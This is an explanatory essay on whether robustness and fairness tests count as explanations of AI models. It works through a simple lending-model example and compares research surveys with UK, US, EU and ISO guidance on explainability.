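# Do robustness tests and fairness tests count as explanations of an AI model?

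## What explainability, robustness and fairness mean, and what a test of each measures

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a field of computer science that develops ways to make AI models understandable to people. Demand for it rose with deep neural networks, whose millions of parameters interact in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. Two neighbouring fields study whether a model keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change (robustness) and whether it treats groups of people, or similar individuals, alike (algorithmic fairness). Both fields have standard tests, and surveys of XAI differ on whether to include those tests among its techniques, partly because the words "explainability", "robustness" and "fairness" are used loosely.

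### A lending model

In this literature, a model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a loan application, and returns an output f(x), such as a refusal. Machine learning fits this function to past examples instead of having a programmer write it out, as in older software.

Take a lender whose model has three inputs: yearly income, existing debt, and postcode, which is either A or B. With amounts in thousands, the lender approves an application if

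income − debt − (10 if the postcode is B) ≥ 30

and refuses it otherwise. Ana earns 45, owes 12 and lives in postcode B. Her score is 45 − 12 − 10 = 23, so the lender refuses her. With 7 more income she would reach 30 and get the loan. With an address in postcode A she would score 33 and get it too. The model has no input for sex, ethnicity or any other group membership. All the same, when the lender runs it on 100 applicants from each of two groups, it approves 60 from one and 42 from the other.

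Real credit models have far more inputs and rarely use such a simple formula, but anyone can check this one's arithmetic by hand.

### Explainability

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to people, or to present it to them "in understandable terms". They started from a dictionary entry for "interpret", and they concede that a formal definition of explanation is still missing. They objected that researchers judged interpretability on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis, and they proposed experiments on people instead. For instance, a researcher might show someone an explanation and an input, then check whether that person can predict the model's output. The definition emphasizes presenting something in terms people understand, but leaves fairly open what that something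 must be about.

The computer scientist Tim Miller has a stricter requirement for content, which is that the observer must understand a cause. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" and treats "explainability" as a synonym. Miller's review of research in philosophy and psychology adds that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than something else. Ana may want to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and the answer is that she fell 7 short. If she wants to know why it refused her but approved a colleague with the same salary and debt, the answer is the postcode. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is a good one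 and need not describe how the system reached it.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) give a third definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works. They call an AI system explainable to a given audience if it produces "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". They specify the audience because it affects which details or reasons are useful and whether they make anything clear. For example, logistic regression meets all their criteria for a transparent model, but they acknowledge that a non-expert may still need further explanation of it.

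An explanation can meet one definition and fail another. A letter telling Ana that the lender "looked at her overall finances" is in understandable terms but doesn't tell her the cause of the decision. A printout of every multiplication inside a neural network contains the whole cause in a form that no one can take in. The lending formula explains the decision to the engineer who maintains it but may not explain it to Ana, so under the audience-relative definition, whether the model is explainable depends on the audience. All three definitions involve a person coming to understand something. In the sense they share, explainability is the degree to which people can understand how or why a model produces its outputs.

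Nobody has since turned this into an agreed formal definition. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that authors still disagree about whether interpretability and explainability are different things. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, write that neither term has a formal definition in AI. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report no consensus on what an explanation is. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. The figures are rough, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if many of the answers were wrong.

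Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt counterfactual explanations from the charge of vagueness. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to be different. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formula: among all inputs x′ for which the model returns the desired output, find the one that minimises a penalty θ(x′, x) for moving away from the actual input x. For Ana, the explanation depends on θ. If only income may change, the explanation is "7 more income". If income and debt may both change and θ is straight-line distance, the nearest approved application has 3.5 more income and 3.5 less debt. If θ counts how many inputs change, "postcode A" has the same penalty as any other single change.

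Feature attribution, the other widely used type, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. LIME does this by running the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and fitting a simple linear model to the results. SHAP is based on game theory and averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose we compare Ana with a reference applicant who earns 50, owes 10 and lives in postcode A, and so scores 40. Ana scores 17 less. Because the score is a plain sum, the order makes no difference, and the attribution is −5 for income, −2 for debt and −10 for postcode.

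### Robustness

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of 560 papers, calls robustness ill-defined and sorts uses of the word into two main branches. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate changes to an input, while natural robustness concerns changes that occur without anyone choosing them, such as noise in a dark photograph.

The sharpest definition belongs to the adversarial branch and concerns one input at a time. As *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states it, a model is locally robust at x if no input within distance ε of x gets a different output:

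for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

An x′ that breaks the condition is an adversarial example. The value of p determines how distance is measured. With p = 0, the distance is the number of inputs that differ. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, and with p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single input. A verification program proves the condition for every x′ in range. An attack program searches for an x′ that breaks it, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

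If Ana's postcode stays fixed and her income and debt can each change by at most ε, her score can rise by at most 2ε, with ε more income and ε less debt. She needs 7 more points, so the refusal is robust for every ε below 3.5 and flips at 3.5. The test outputs only this threshold. The threshold would be about 4.95 under straight-line distance, and 7 if the tester adds up the changes to the two inputs. If the postcode can vary too, changing it alone is enough to overturn the refusal. "The decision is robust" therefore means very little unless the tester specifies the distance measure and which inputs can change.

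The threshold also differs from applicant to applicant. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that an input deep inside a region with a single label should have high robustness, while a tiny value may be acceptable for one close to the boundary. The condition also does not test whether the output is right, so a model that refuses everybody is locally robust at every input and every ε.

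In the natural branch, robustness means that a model stays accurate when conditions change. To test this, the lender would take applicants from before and after a recession, compare the model's decisions with who repaid, and report an accuracy figure for each group. Unlike the local test, this one requires the true answers, and its result describes a population rather than Ana in particular.

### Fairness

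Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out the standard criteria. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, A for the protected attribute and Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. *Statistical parity* requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The lender's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 42% in the other. A test of this criterion gives a difference of 18 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. The tester needs to know each applicant's group, even though the model does not use that information.

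Leaving the protected attribute out of the model does not prevent such a gap, since postcode, income and debt may all carry information about it. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple example in which the protected attribute is the square of another feature, and a linear model uses only that other feature. The protected attribute then gets an attribution of zero for every input, but the model still fails statistical parity.

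*Equalized odds* requires equal error rates in both groups. The approval rate must be the same in each group among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. This test can give the opposite result to the selection ratio on the same decisions. If the 60 and the 42 whom the lender approved are exactly the people who would repay, the model makes no errors in either group and passes, while the selection ratio stays at 0.70. In practice the lender could not run this test in full, because it never learns whether Ana would have repaid. Popoola and Sheppard cite the known result that when the groups differ in their underlying rates, a model cannot in general satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration at once. Calibration requires a predicted probability to mean the same thing in every group.

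*Individual fairness* drops the groups and requires similar treatment of similar people:

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · D(x, x′)

Here D measures how different two people are in ways that matter for the task, d measures how differently the model treats them, and L is a constant. Compare Ana with an approved applicant who differs from her only in having a postcode A address. If D ignores postcodes, the distance between the two applicants is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and the model fails whatever the value of L. If D counts the postcode as a relevant difference, the model may pass. Whoever runs the test therefore has to make an ethical judgement about which differences D should count. The condition is similar in form to local robustness, since both forbid a large change in output for a small change in input.

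### Four activities that share a vocabulary

Researchers relate explainability, robustness and fairness in different ways, which can be confusing. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat fairness and robustness as separate properties that an interpretable model makes easier to check. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that, from a social standpoint, explainability can be seen as the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness. Moshkovitz and colleagues list robustness and fairness among the properties an *explanation* should have. Together, the terms cover at least four different activities.

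One is testing a model's robustness or fairness, as in the calculations above. These tests are run on f, and the result is a number or a pass or fail.

Testing whether explanations are robust or fair is different from testing the model itself. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) proposed that similar inputs should produce similar explanations, and found that the popular methods did badly by that standard. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) showed that a little noise in the input visibly changes most methods' explanations even when the underlying model is robust. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced each exact numerical value with a representative value for its range. The predicted class changed in only 0.8–5.8% of cases, but the SHAP attribution changed materially in a large majority of cases.

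Artelt and colleagues say explicitly that they are not interested in the model's robustness. They give an example in which a lender rejects two applicants with similar finances, telling one that a minor rise in income would be enough and the other that a major rise and several further changes are necessary. They also prove that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, adding random noise of variance 1 to each input moves the closest counterfactual by an expected squared distance of d − 1. The old and new counterfactuals both lie on the decision boundary, so noise perpendicular to the boundary has no effect, while noise in the other d − 1 directions shifts the counterfactual by its full amount. The expected squared distance therefore grows from a negligible 1 with two inputs to a substantial 49 with fifty.

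Explanations can themselves be tested for fairness. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how faithfully simple models used as explanations imitate complicated ones for each subgroup in four datasets. Fidelity differed between subgroups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it fell as much as 21% below the average. They also proved that the approval gap between two groups changes in the simple model by exactly the difference between its average errors in those groups. Suppose the lender's real model approves 60 people in one group and 42 in the other, while the simple model approves 55 and 47. The simple model's average errors are −5 and +5, a difference of 10 points, so it shows a gap of 8 points instead of 18. An explanation with uneven errors can therefore make a lender look fairer than it is. Explanations can also be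 unequal when decisions are equal. Popoola and Sheppard describe two applicants who are identical except for their group and who both get the loan, but the same debt counts more heavily against one of them in the explanations.

Explaining *why* a model is fragile or unfair takes further analysis beyond measuring the problem. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) adapts SHAP so that the feature contributions add up to the statistical parity gap instead of an individual's score. Applied to the lender, the method would divide the 18 points among income, debt and postcode. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of such methods, warns that a split by feature ignores possible causal links between the features, such as an effect of postcode on income. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use one framework both to measure unfairness and to find its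 sources, and in US census data they trace a gender gap to age, working hours and marital status. Explanations of fragility are less settled. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reviews competing accounts of why neural networks can perform so well on new data yet be so sensitive to small perturbations, and reports that researchers do not agree on the answer.

The remaining case, and the disputed one, is treating a test result as an explanation in its own right. *A.I. Robustness* sorts the links between robustness and explainability research into three groups: explanations that help to make models robust, tests of how robust explanations are, and robustness methods that make a model harder to explain. None of these groups includes a robustness result that is itself the explanation. Yet a lender could truthfully tell an auditor that the approval ratio is 0.70, or tell Ana that no shift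 of less than 3.5 in her income and her debt would have changed the outcome. Both statements come from running the model on chosen inputs. The dispute is over whether they help the auditor or Ana understand anything about how or why the model produces its outputs.

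## How research surveys classify the three properties

Some surveys classify both fairness tests and robustness tests as explanation methods. Others treat explainability, fairness and robustness as separate properties, describe explanation as a means to the other two, or make it the foundation of everything else. These classifications conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys are not all classifying the same kind of thing.

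### Tests filed as explanation methods

*Explainable AI* (Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis, 2020) is the survey that most clearly includes fairness and sensitivity analysis within interpretability. It sorts interpretability methods by purpose into four groups: those that explain existing black-box models, such as LIME and SHAP; those that build models simple enough to read directly; those that promote fairness; and those that analyse how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in the input. It calls machine learning fairness "a sub-domain of machine learning interpretability".

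Linardatos and colleagues give no argument for this. They also link interpretability to identifying cause and effect between a system's inputs and outputs, and one of the methods they list, disparate impact testing, meets that standard poorly. It compares a model's predictions and errors across demographic groups, and the lender would use it to calculate its approval ratio of 0.70. They concede that the method can assess a model's fairness but gives no insight into the causes of any bias it finds, and that it may miss discrimination confined to a small part of the population.

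Many of the other methods in the fairness group change a model or its training data without reporting anything about the model. Reweighing, for instance, gives each past record a weight before training. The weight is the share of records with the same group and outcome that one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose the lender trains a new model on its 200 past decisions, with 60 approvals out of 100 in one group and 42 out of 100 in the other. Approvals make up 51% of all decisions and each group is half of the applicants, so one would expect approvals from the less successful group to make up 25.5% of the records. They actually make up 21%, so each of those 42 records gets a weight of 25.5/21, or about 1.21. The 60 approvals in the other group each get 25.5/30 = 0.85. Both groups now count as having 51 approvals, and a model trained on the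 weighted records should treat them more evenly.

The sensitivity group contains different kinds of methods. One kind, which Linardatos and colleagues call traditional sensitivity analysis, gives each input an index for the share of the output's variance that it contributes. Suppose that among the lender's applicants income has a variance of 100 and debt a variance of 25, that half of them live in each postcode, and that the three inputs are unrelated. Living in one of the postcodes takes 10 points off the score, so postcode adds a variance of 25. The score's total variance is 150, and the indices are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for debt and postcode. These indices could be read as a feature attribution for the whole model instead of for one applicant.

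The rest of the sensitivity group consists of methods for generating adversarial examples. Linardatos and colleagues also concede that these examples resemble counterfactuals but "do not focus on explaining the model, but on misleading it". However, an attacker's intention is weak evidence about what someone else could learn from the attack. Intention also fails to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. Linardatos and colleagues say that the inventors of counterfactual explanations weren't trying to reveal a system's inner workings either, yet the survey places counterfactuals among the methods that explain black-box models.

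By the survey's own account, much of the work it files under fairness and sensitivity is not meant to explain a model. The four groups work better as a list of what people want from machine learning. The survey's introduction supports this reading, since it credits the revival of XAI to the need for "trustworthy, fair, robust, high performing models".

### Surveys and methods papers from 2025 and 2026

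Later work has adopted the scheme only in part. *EVolutionary Independent DEtermiNistiC Explanation* (Dentamaro, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four groups under slightly different names, such as "Equity Promoters" for the fairness methods and "Sensitivity Analyzers" for the sensitivity methods. But the paper presents a new explanation method and compares it with LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which all explain existing models. It includes the fairness methods in its overview of the field but not in this comparison.

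*Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends*, a 2025 survey, classifies sensitivity analysis as an explanation method, among those that estimate the importance of features by changing the inputs and recording the effect. Yet it says sensitivity analysis is used to verify that a model's outputs stay stable under deliberate perturbation, which is what a robustness test does. Feature importance and output stability are different results, even if the same runs of the model can supply both.

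Popoola and Sheppard (2026) cite Linardatos and colleagues for their taxonomy of XAI but have no category for fairness or sensitivity methods. They classify methods by scope (one prediction or the whole model), by whether they work on any model or only some, by type of explanation (feature importances, counterfactuals, rules, examples or concepts), and by timing. Their paper is about fairness throughout, so lack of interest is very unlikely to explain its absence from the taxonomy.

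Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough attempt to include tests in explainability. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, they describe the survey by Linardatos and colleagues as a rare one that covers robustness and fairness. They want to go further and explain every stage of a data-analysis project, from the quality of the data to how a system communicates with its users. They divide the explanation of results into two parts. "Model output" contains the familiar techniques, which explain the rationale behind a model's decisions. "Model quality" contains error analysis, performance summaries and fairness assessment, with metrics that include statistical parity and equalized odds. They write that this second part "explains the model's performance".

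This is a very broad use of "explain". If an approval ratio of 0.70 explains the lender's model because it shows an auditor how the model performs, then a plain accuracy figure explains it too. Paterakis and colleagues accept this and include accuracy in their list. They also acknowledge that XAI has mainly dealt with model outputs, while fields such as fairness research and error analysis have studied quality in isolation.

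Their glossary defines each property separately. In their diagram of trustworthiness, robustness supports stability, fairness supports responsibility, and explainability contributes separately. They also list adversarial examples among explanations by example, although Linardatos and colleagues had denied that such examples aim to explain. The same 2025 paper therefore treats fairness as distinct from explainability but fairness assessment as a kind of explanation.

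Most researchers appear to treat interpretability and fairness as separate concerns. *Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification* (2025) reports that most work on image classifiers evaluates a model with fairness metrics and then analyses its interpretability as a separate exercise. The paper's own framework combines the two, but it uses metrics to establish that a model is unfair and interpretability tools to diagnose why.

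### Separate properties with links between them

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier survey from software testing, classifies the properties in a similar way. It covers 144 papers on finding bugs in machine learning systems, and defines a bug as any imperfection that makes a system's actual condition differ from the required one. The requirements, which it calls testing properties, include correctness, robustness, fairness, privacy, efficiency and interpretability. Of the 144 papers, 93 centre on correctness and robustness, and only a few test interpretability.

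In this scheme, interpretability is a property a tester might check for, not something a test provides. A tester could ask whether the lender's model is robust, fair and understandable to people, and each question would need its own test. The workflow that Zhang and colleagues describe also separates finding a fault from understanding it. Running the tests produces a bug report, which developers then use to reproduce, locate and repair the bug. Zhang and colleagues warn that locating a bug can be hard in machine learning, because errors may grow or disappear as they pass through the data, the learning program and the software framework.

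*A.I. Robustness*, a 2022 survey of robustness research, describes explainability, fairness and testing as neighbouring fields. It links robustness to explainability, and also to fairness in two ways. Some studies examine whether fairness metrics and methods are robust to perturbations, and others examine the trade-offs that arise when developers make a model more robust. The survey describes testing as broader than robustness research because it covers unexpected behaviour other than fragility, but also as narrower because testers look for problems without fixing them.

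The three properties are distinct, but a single technique can serve more than one of them. For example, the survey discusses methods for finding "unknown unknowns", which are typically errors on inputs unlike the training data. According to the survey, these methods usually fall within explainability, but developers can also apply them directly to make a model more robust.

### Explanation as a means, or as a foundation

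In a 2019 survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list nine goals that researchers pursue through explainability. One is fairness, and another is confidence, which they describe as a generalisation of robustness and stability. Neither was a leading goal in the literature at the time. They list 14 works under fairness and 15 under confidence, compared with more than 100 under informativeness, the goal of giving people enough information to use a model's output in their own decisions.

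On this view, an explanation helps someone find out whether a model is fair, but that doesn't mean every way of finding out is an explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make a similar point about two other goals, warning that a model can be trustworthy, or transferable to new problems, without being explainable.

However, the survey's discussion of techniques, as opposed to goals, includes something very like a robustness test. The survey sorts techniques by the kind of explanation and then by method, and gives sensitivity analysis as an example of a method. Its diagram illustrates local explanations with the question of what happens to a prediction if the input features change slightly, which a local robustness test answers. It also lists "hints on what could perturb the model" as one of three things that a practical interpretation may provide, and an adversarial example is such a hint.

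*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) lists six pillars of responsible AI, similar to those in government lists: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. It treats explainability as the foundation of all six, whereas other authors had made it an additional pillar, and concludes that responsible AI could not exist without it.

The review's evidence consists of studies in which explanations served a purpose beyond explanation itself. One study examined models that predict whether juvenile offenders will reoffend. Researchers needed LIME to see which inputs the models were using, and found that they relied largely on fixed characteristics, such as sex and nationality, wherever these were available. They needed separate disparity metrics to find that including those characteristics also widened the gaps between groups, with men and foreigners significantly more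 likely to be wrongly predicted to reoffend.

Studies like this support the claim that explanations are useful to people working on fairness, but they don't show that fairness work depends on explanations. The lender can calculate its ratio of 0.70 without any explanation method. In one study of robustness, it was robustness that helped explainability. Researchers trained image models with and without adversarial data and examined their saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. The maps from the robust models were closer to the target maps. The review calls explainability's contribution to privacy indirect. It also cites attacks that were slightly more likely to reconstruct training images or copy a model when the model came with a certain type of visual explanation. This evidence is too weak to establish explainability as the foundation for all six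 pillars.

### Why the classifications conflict

Survey authors disagree about how to classify even the methods that everyone accepts as explanations. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches to building a taxonomy. Some authors sort methods by how they work, for example by perturbing inputs or exploiting the structure of a network. Others sort them by what they produce, such as feature importances, examples or a surrogate (a simpler model that imitates the original). A third group uses several independent dimensions, such as stage and scope, and the rest combine all three approaches in one diagram.

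Papers classify LIME differently because it fits a simple surrogate model and reports feature importances from that surrogate. Some file it under surrogates and others under feature importance, and both are right. In the mixed taxonomies, the usual categories are simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith points out that LIME could plausibly go into all four, even though the diagrams suggest that a method belongs in only one. Some conflicts are harder to excuse, such as the one over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which are both attribution methods for neural networks. One paper classifies only DeepLIFT as perturbation-based, while another classifies only Integrated Gradients that way.

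Speith recommends classifying each method along several dimensions and allowing more than one value on many of them. Speith's taxonomy has no place for fairness or robustness methods, but the diagnosis applies to them too. Zhang and colleagues sort *properties* of models, while Speith compares classifications of *techniques*. Linardatos and colleagues sort by *purpose*, as do Barredo Arrieta and colleagues in their list of goals.

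Of these, only properties give a reason for exclusive categories. Each has its own criterion, and a model can meet one and fail another. The lending formula is easy to explain, but it fails statistical parity. A model that refuses everybody passes statistical parity and is robust at every input, however useless it may be. Learning that a model is explainable therefore leaves its fairness and its robustness open, which is a good reason to define the three separately. (The separation is not perfectly clean, since individual fairness has nearly the same form as local robustness.)

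The techniques give no reason to separate the three properties. LIME, an adversarial attack and a check on whether a different postcode changes Ana's result all run the model on altered inputs, so a category called "perturbation" would include all of them. Some researchers even argue that explanations and test results are mathematically the same kind of object. The purposes also overlap, since the lender might run one procedure both to answer Ana's complaint and to look for discrimination.

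Paterakis and colleagues can define fairness as a separate property and still list fairness assessment among the things to explain to users, because their glossary classifies properties while their taxonomy classifies what an audience might want to know. For the same reason, a survey's choice of headings can't settle whether robustness and fairness tests count as explanations. Robustness and explainability are different properties, but that doesn't imply that a robustness test can't explain anything. Similarly, putting fairness methods under the heading of interpretability doesn't make a reweighted set of loan records an explanation.

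### One score in several boxes

*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* gives a robustness score called CERScore as one of its examples, and it is a good test of this diagnosis. The score is the average distance between each input in a set and its counterfactual explanation. Of two models, the one with the higher score counts as more robust. Computing the score requires no knowledge of a model's internal structure, and in its developers' experiments the scores were consistent with established robustness benchmarks.

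Suppose the lender calculates the robustness score from three applicants. Ana is 7 points short of approval, Ben is 4 points short, and Cleo qualifies with 11 points to spare. If postcodes stay fixed, each applicant's straight-line distance to the decision boundary is their shortfall or surplus divided by √2. The distances are 4.95 for Ana, 2.83 for Ben and 7.78 for Cleo, and they average about 5.19. A rival model that averaged 3 on the same applicants would count as less robust.

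CERScore is both a robustness measure, when classified by property, and a counterfactual search, when classified by technique. It is meant for comparing models, but the lender could also send Ana the counterfactual it found for her while computing the score, which is 3.5 more income and 3.5 less debt.

However, the procedure has two different outputs, and none of these surveys has a category that separates them. One is Ana's counterfactual, a change that would have got her the loan. The other is the average of 5.19, which no longer contains her income or her debt. A lender with a completely different formula could get the same average.

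## How regulators, standards bodies and courts draw the line

Regulators and courts have to settle what a lender must tell Ana and what it must tell an auditor, whereas a survey can leave the classification vague. UK guidance counts fairness and robustness testing as part of an explanation. American and international standards bodies mostly define explainability, robustness and fairness separately. EU law requires some companies to disclose test results, but gives people like Ana a separate right to an explanation.

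### The British guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees data protection in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. Their joint guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, advises organisations on what to tell the people whom such decisions affect. One chapter, *What goes into an explanation?*, adopts a dictionary definition of an explanation as the "details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use almost the same words, but for them the details or reasons must make an AI system's functioning clear. The ICO applies the definition to anything people may want to understand about a decision, and it identifies six types of explanation:

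- **Rationale:** the reasons that led to the decision.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- **Data:** what data went into the decision and into training the model.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
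- **Impact:** how it considered the effects on the person and on society.

Each type has a process-based part, which shows that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, and an outcome-based part, which covers one decision. If Ana asked about fairness, she would learn how the lender had checked its model for bias (process-based) and whether similar applicants got loans (outcome-based).

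The ICO's fairness explanation explicitly includes the results of initial and ongoing fairness testing. The ICO suggests that an organisation could show either that different groups get similar outcomes or that protected characteristics played no part in the results. The lender can't claim similar outcomes, since it approves 60 people in one group and 42 in the other, but it can truthfully tell Ana that ethnicity is not an input to its model. For individual decisions, the ICO suggests using counterfactual scenarios to show whether a similar person of a different ethnicity or gender would have got the same result. The lender's model has no input for either, so changing them never changes the result. Elsewhere in the chapter, the ICO tells designers to watch for hidden proxies, which should lead the lender to examine postcodes. But a letter to Ana could follow the suggestions about testing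 without mentioning her postcode.

The ICO asks for less on robustness. An organisation should explain how it measures robustness, why it chose those measures, and how it stress-tested the system, for example against adversarial attacks or operator error. The ICO asks for the overall accuracy rate at the testing stage and the results of formal verification for reliability, but it doesn't explicitly ask for a robustness score. For individual decisions, it wants assurance that the system operated robustly at the time. Ana would learn that the lender had tested its model's stability, but not necessarily that her refusal flips at 3.5.

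The ICO's guidance is the clearest official case for counting tests as explanations, but its broad use of the word "explanation" weakens that case. It describes only the rationale explanation as being about the "why?" of a decision. The other types cover whatever else a person might reasonably want to know, including contact details for a human review. Those details are useful to Ana but tell her nothing about how the model works, so the ICO calling something an explanation is poor evidence that it helps people understand a model. The ICO also says the main aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person affected. Miller distinguishes justification from explanation, and a fairness result serves the ICO's aim much better than it meets Miller's definition of explanation.

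The ICO takes a broad view of explanation because its research, including citizens' juries, found that what people want to know depends on the context. It also wants people to be able to challenge decisions, and evidence of unequal treatment is a good reason to challenge one.

The guidance is not binding, as ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice* describes it as good practice and not a statutory code under the Data Protection Act 2018. The law has since changed. According to the government's guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may now make significant decisions by purely automated means in more circumstances, provided they adopt safeguards such as giving people information about those decisions.

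In December 2025 the ICO still described the guidance as under review because of the Act. By July 2026 all of the Act's data protection provisions were in force, and the chapter still contained the six types and the passages on fairness testing and stress tests.

A bigger change may come from the statutory code on AI and automated decision-making that the ICO must prepare under regulations that took effect in May 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making* (2026), expected the code later that year. If the code keeps the six types, they will have a much firmer legal footing. In draft guidance on automated decisions published in March 2026, the ICO also tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

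### Separate properties in the standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "explainable and interpretable" and, separately, "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST puts robustness under "valid and reliable" rather than listing it separately, and defines it as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances. It discusses adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". This roughly follows the research literature's division between natural and adversarial robustness.

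NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. It says that transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why".

By these definitions, the lender's approval ratio of 0.70 is not an explanation, because it doesn't represent any mechanism or tell Ana what her refusal means. But it is information about the system's outputs, and NIST bases transparency on how much of that information is available to the people who deal with a system. Publishing the ratio would therefore make the lender more transparent. It wouldn't close the gap in approvals, and NIST warns that a transparent system isn't necessarily fair. NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

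The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI drew similar lines in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Its seven requirements include technical robustness and safety; transparency, which covers explainability; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Like the research surveys that classify by property, both frameworks leave open whether a test of one property can also serve as an explanation.

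A specification from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, is more helpful because it both defines explainability and classifies methods. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines explainability as the property that enables a given audience to "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025, six months before publication, defines behaviour as any observable effect of a decision process, including a single decision, a relationship among several decisions, and a statistical property of all of a system's decisions.

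If the draft's definition is right, most test results describe a model's behaviour without giving reasons for it. The approval ratio is a statistical property of the lender's decisions, and local robustness is a relationship among decisions on similar applications. The lender's model would be explainable to an auditor who could understand why the 18-point gap exists, or why Ana's refusal is stable. An auditor who knew only that the gap exists would still need an explanation for it.

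However, some robustness results could count as explanations under the draft. It defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification, expressed in a way that humans can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing it, whatever actually affected the system. The threshold of 3.5 couldn't count as a justification on its own, but Ana's full robustness result could. That result is that the lender refuses everyone in postcode B whose income is less than 3.5 away from 45 and whose debt is less than 3.5 away from 12. Ana fits that description, so the result is sufficient to conclude that the lender refuses her. It could therefore count as an explanation, although it doesn't reveal how the model combines the three inputs.

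The specification draws the line less clearly for methods. In its introduction, ISO/IEC accepts that "fairness frameworks" can contribute to understanding a system's behaviour, but it calls them complementary and leaves them out of scope. Yet its catalogue of explainability methods has a group called empirical analysis, which includes fine-grained evaluation and error analysis. If an auditor breaks down the lender's errors by region to see where the model does badly, that looks like empirical analysis, but breaking down the same errors by ethnicity to check for equalized odds looks like a fairness framework. The calculation is the same, so the boundary seems to depend on the auditor's purpose.

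### NIST's "knowledge limits"

An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), defines an explanation much more broadly, as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The report calls this definition deliberately broad. Even a siren can be an explanation if its pitch or pattern tells people something about a system's status. The report also mentions model cards, short documents about a model that commonly include its test results for different groups. An approval ratio could therefore count as an explanation under this definition, even though the report lists robustness and fairness as characteristics distinct from explainability.

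Under their next two principles, an explanation should also be understandable to its intended audience and correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. The approval ratio gives no reason for any output. But Phillips and colleagues count a system's design, documentation and information about its data as part of its "process", so a lender could argue that its fairness testing is part of the process too.

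The remaining principle, knowledge limits, comes closest to robustness. A system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The report's example is a program that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program could reply that it found no bird, which Phillips and colleagues call "both an answer and an explanation". If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program could report that instead of guessing the species.

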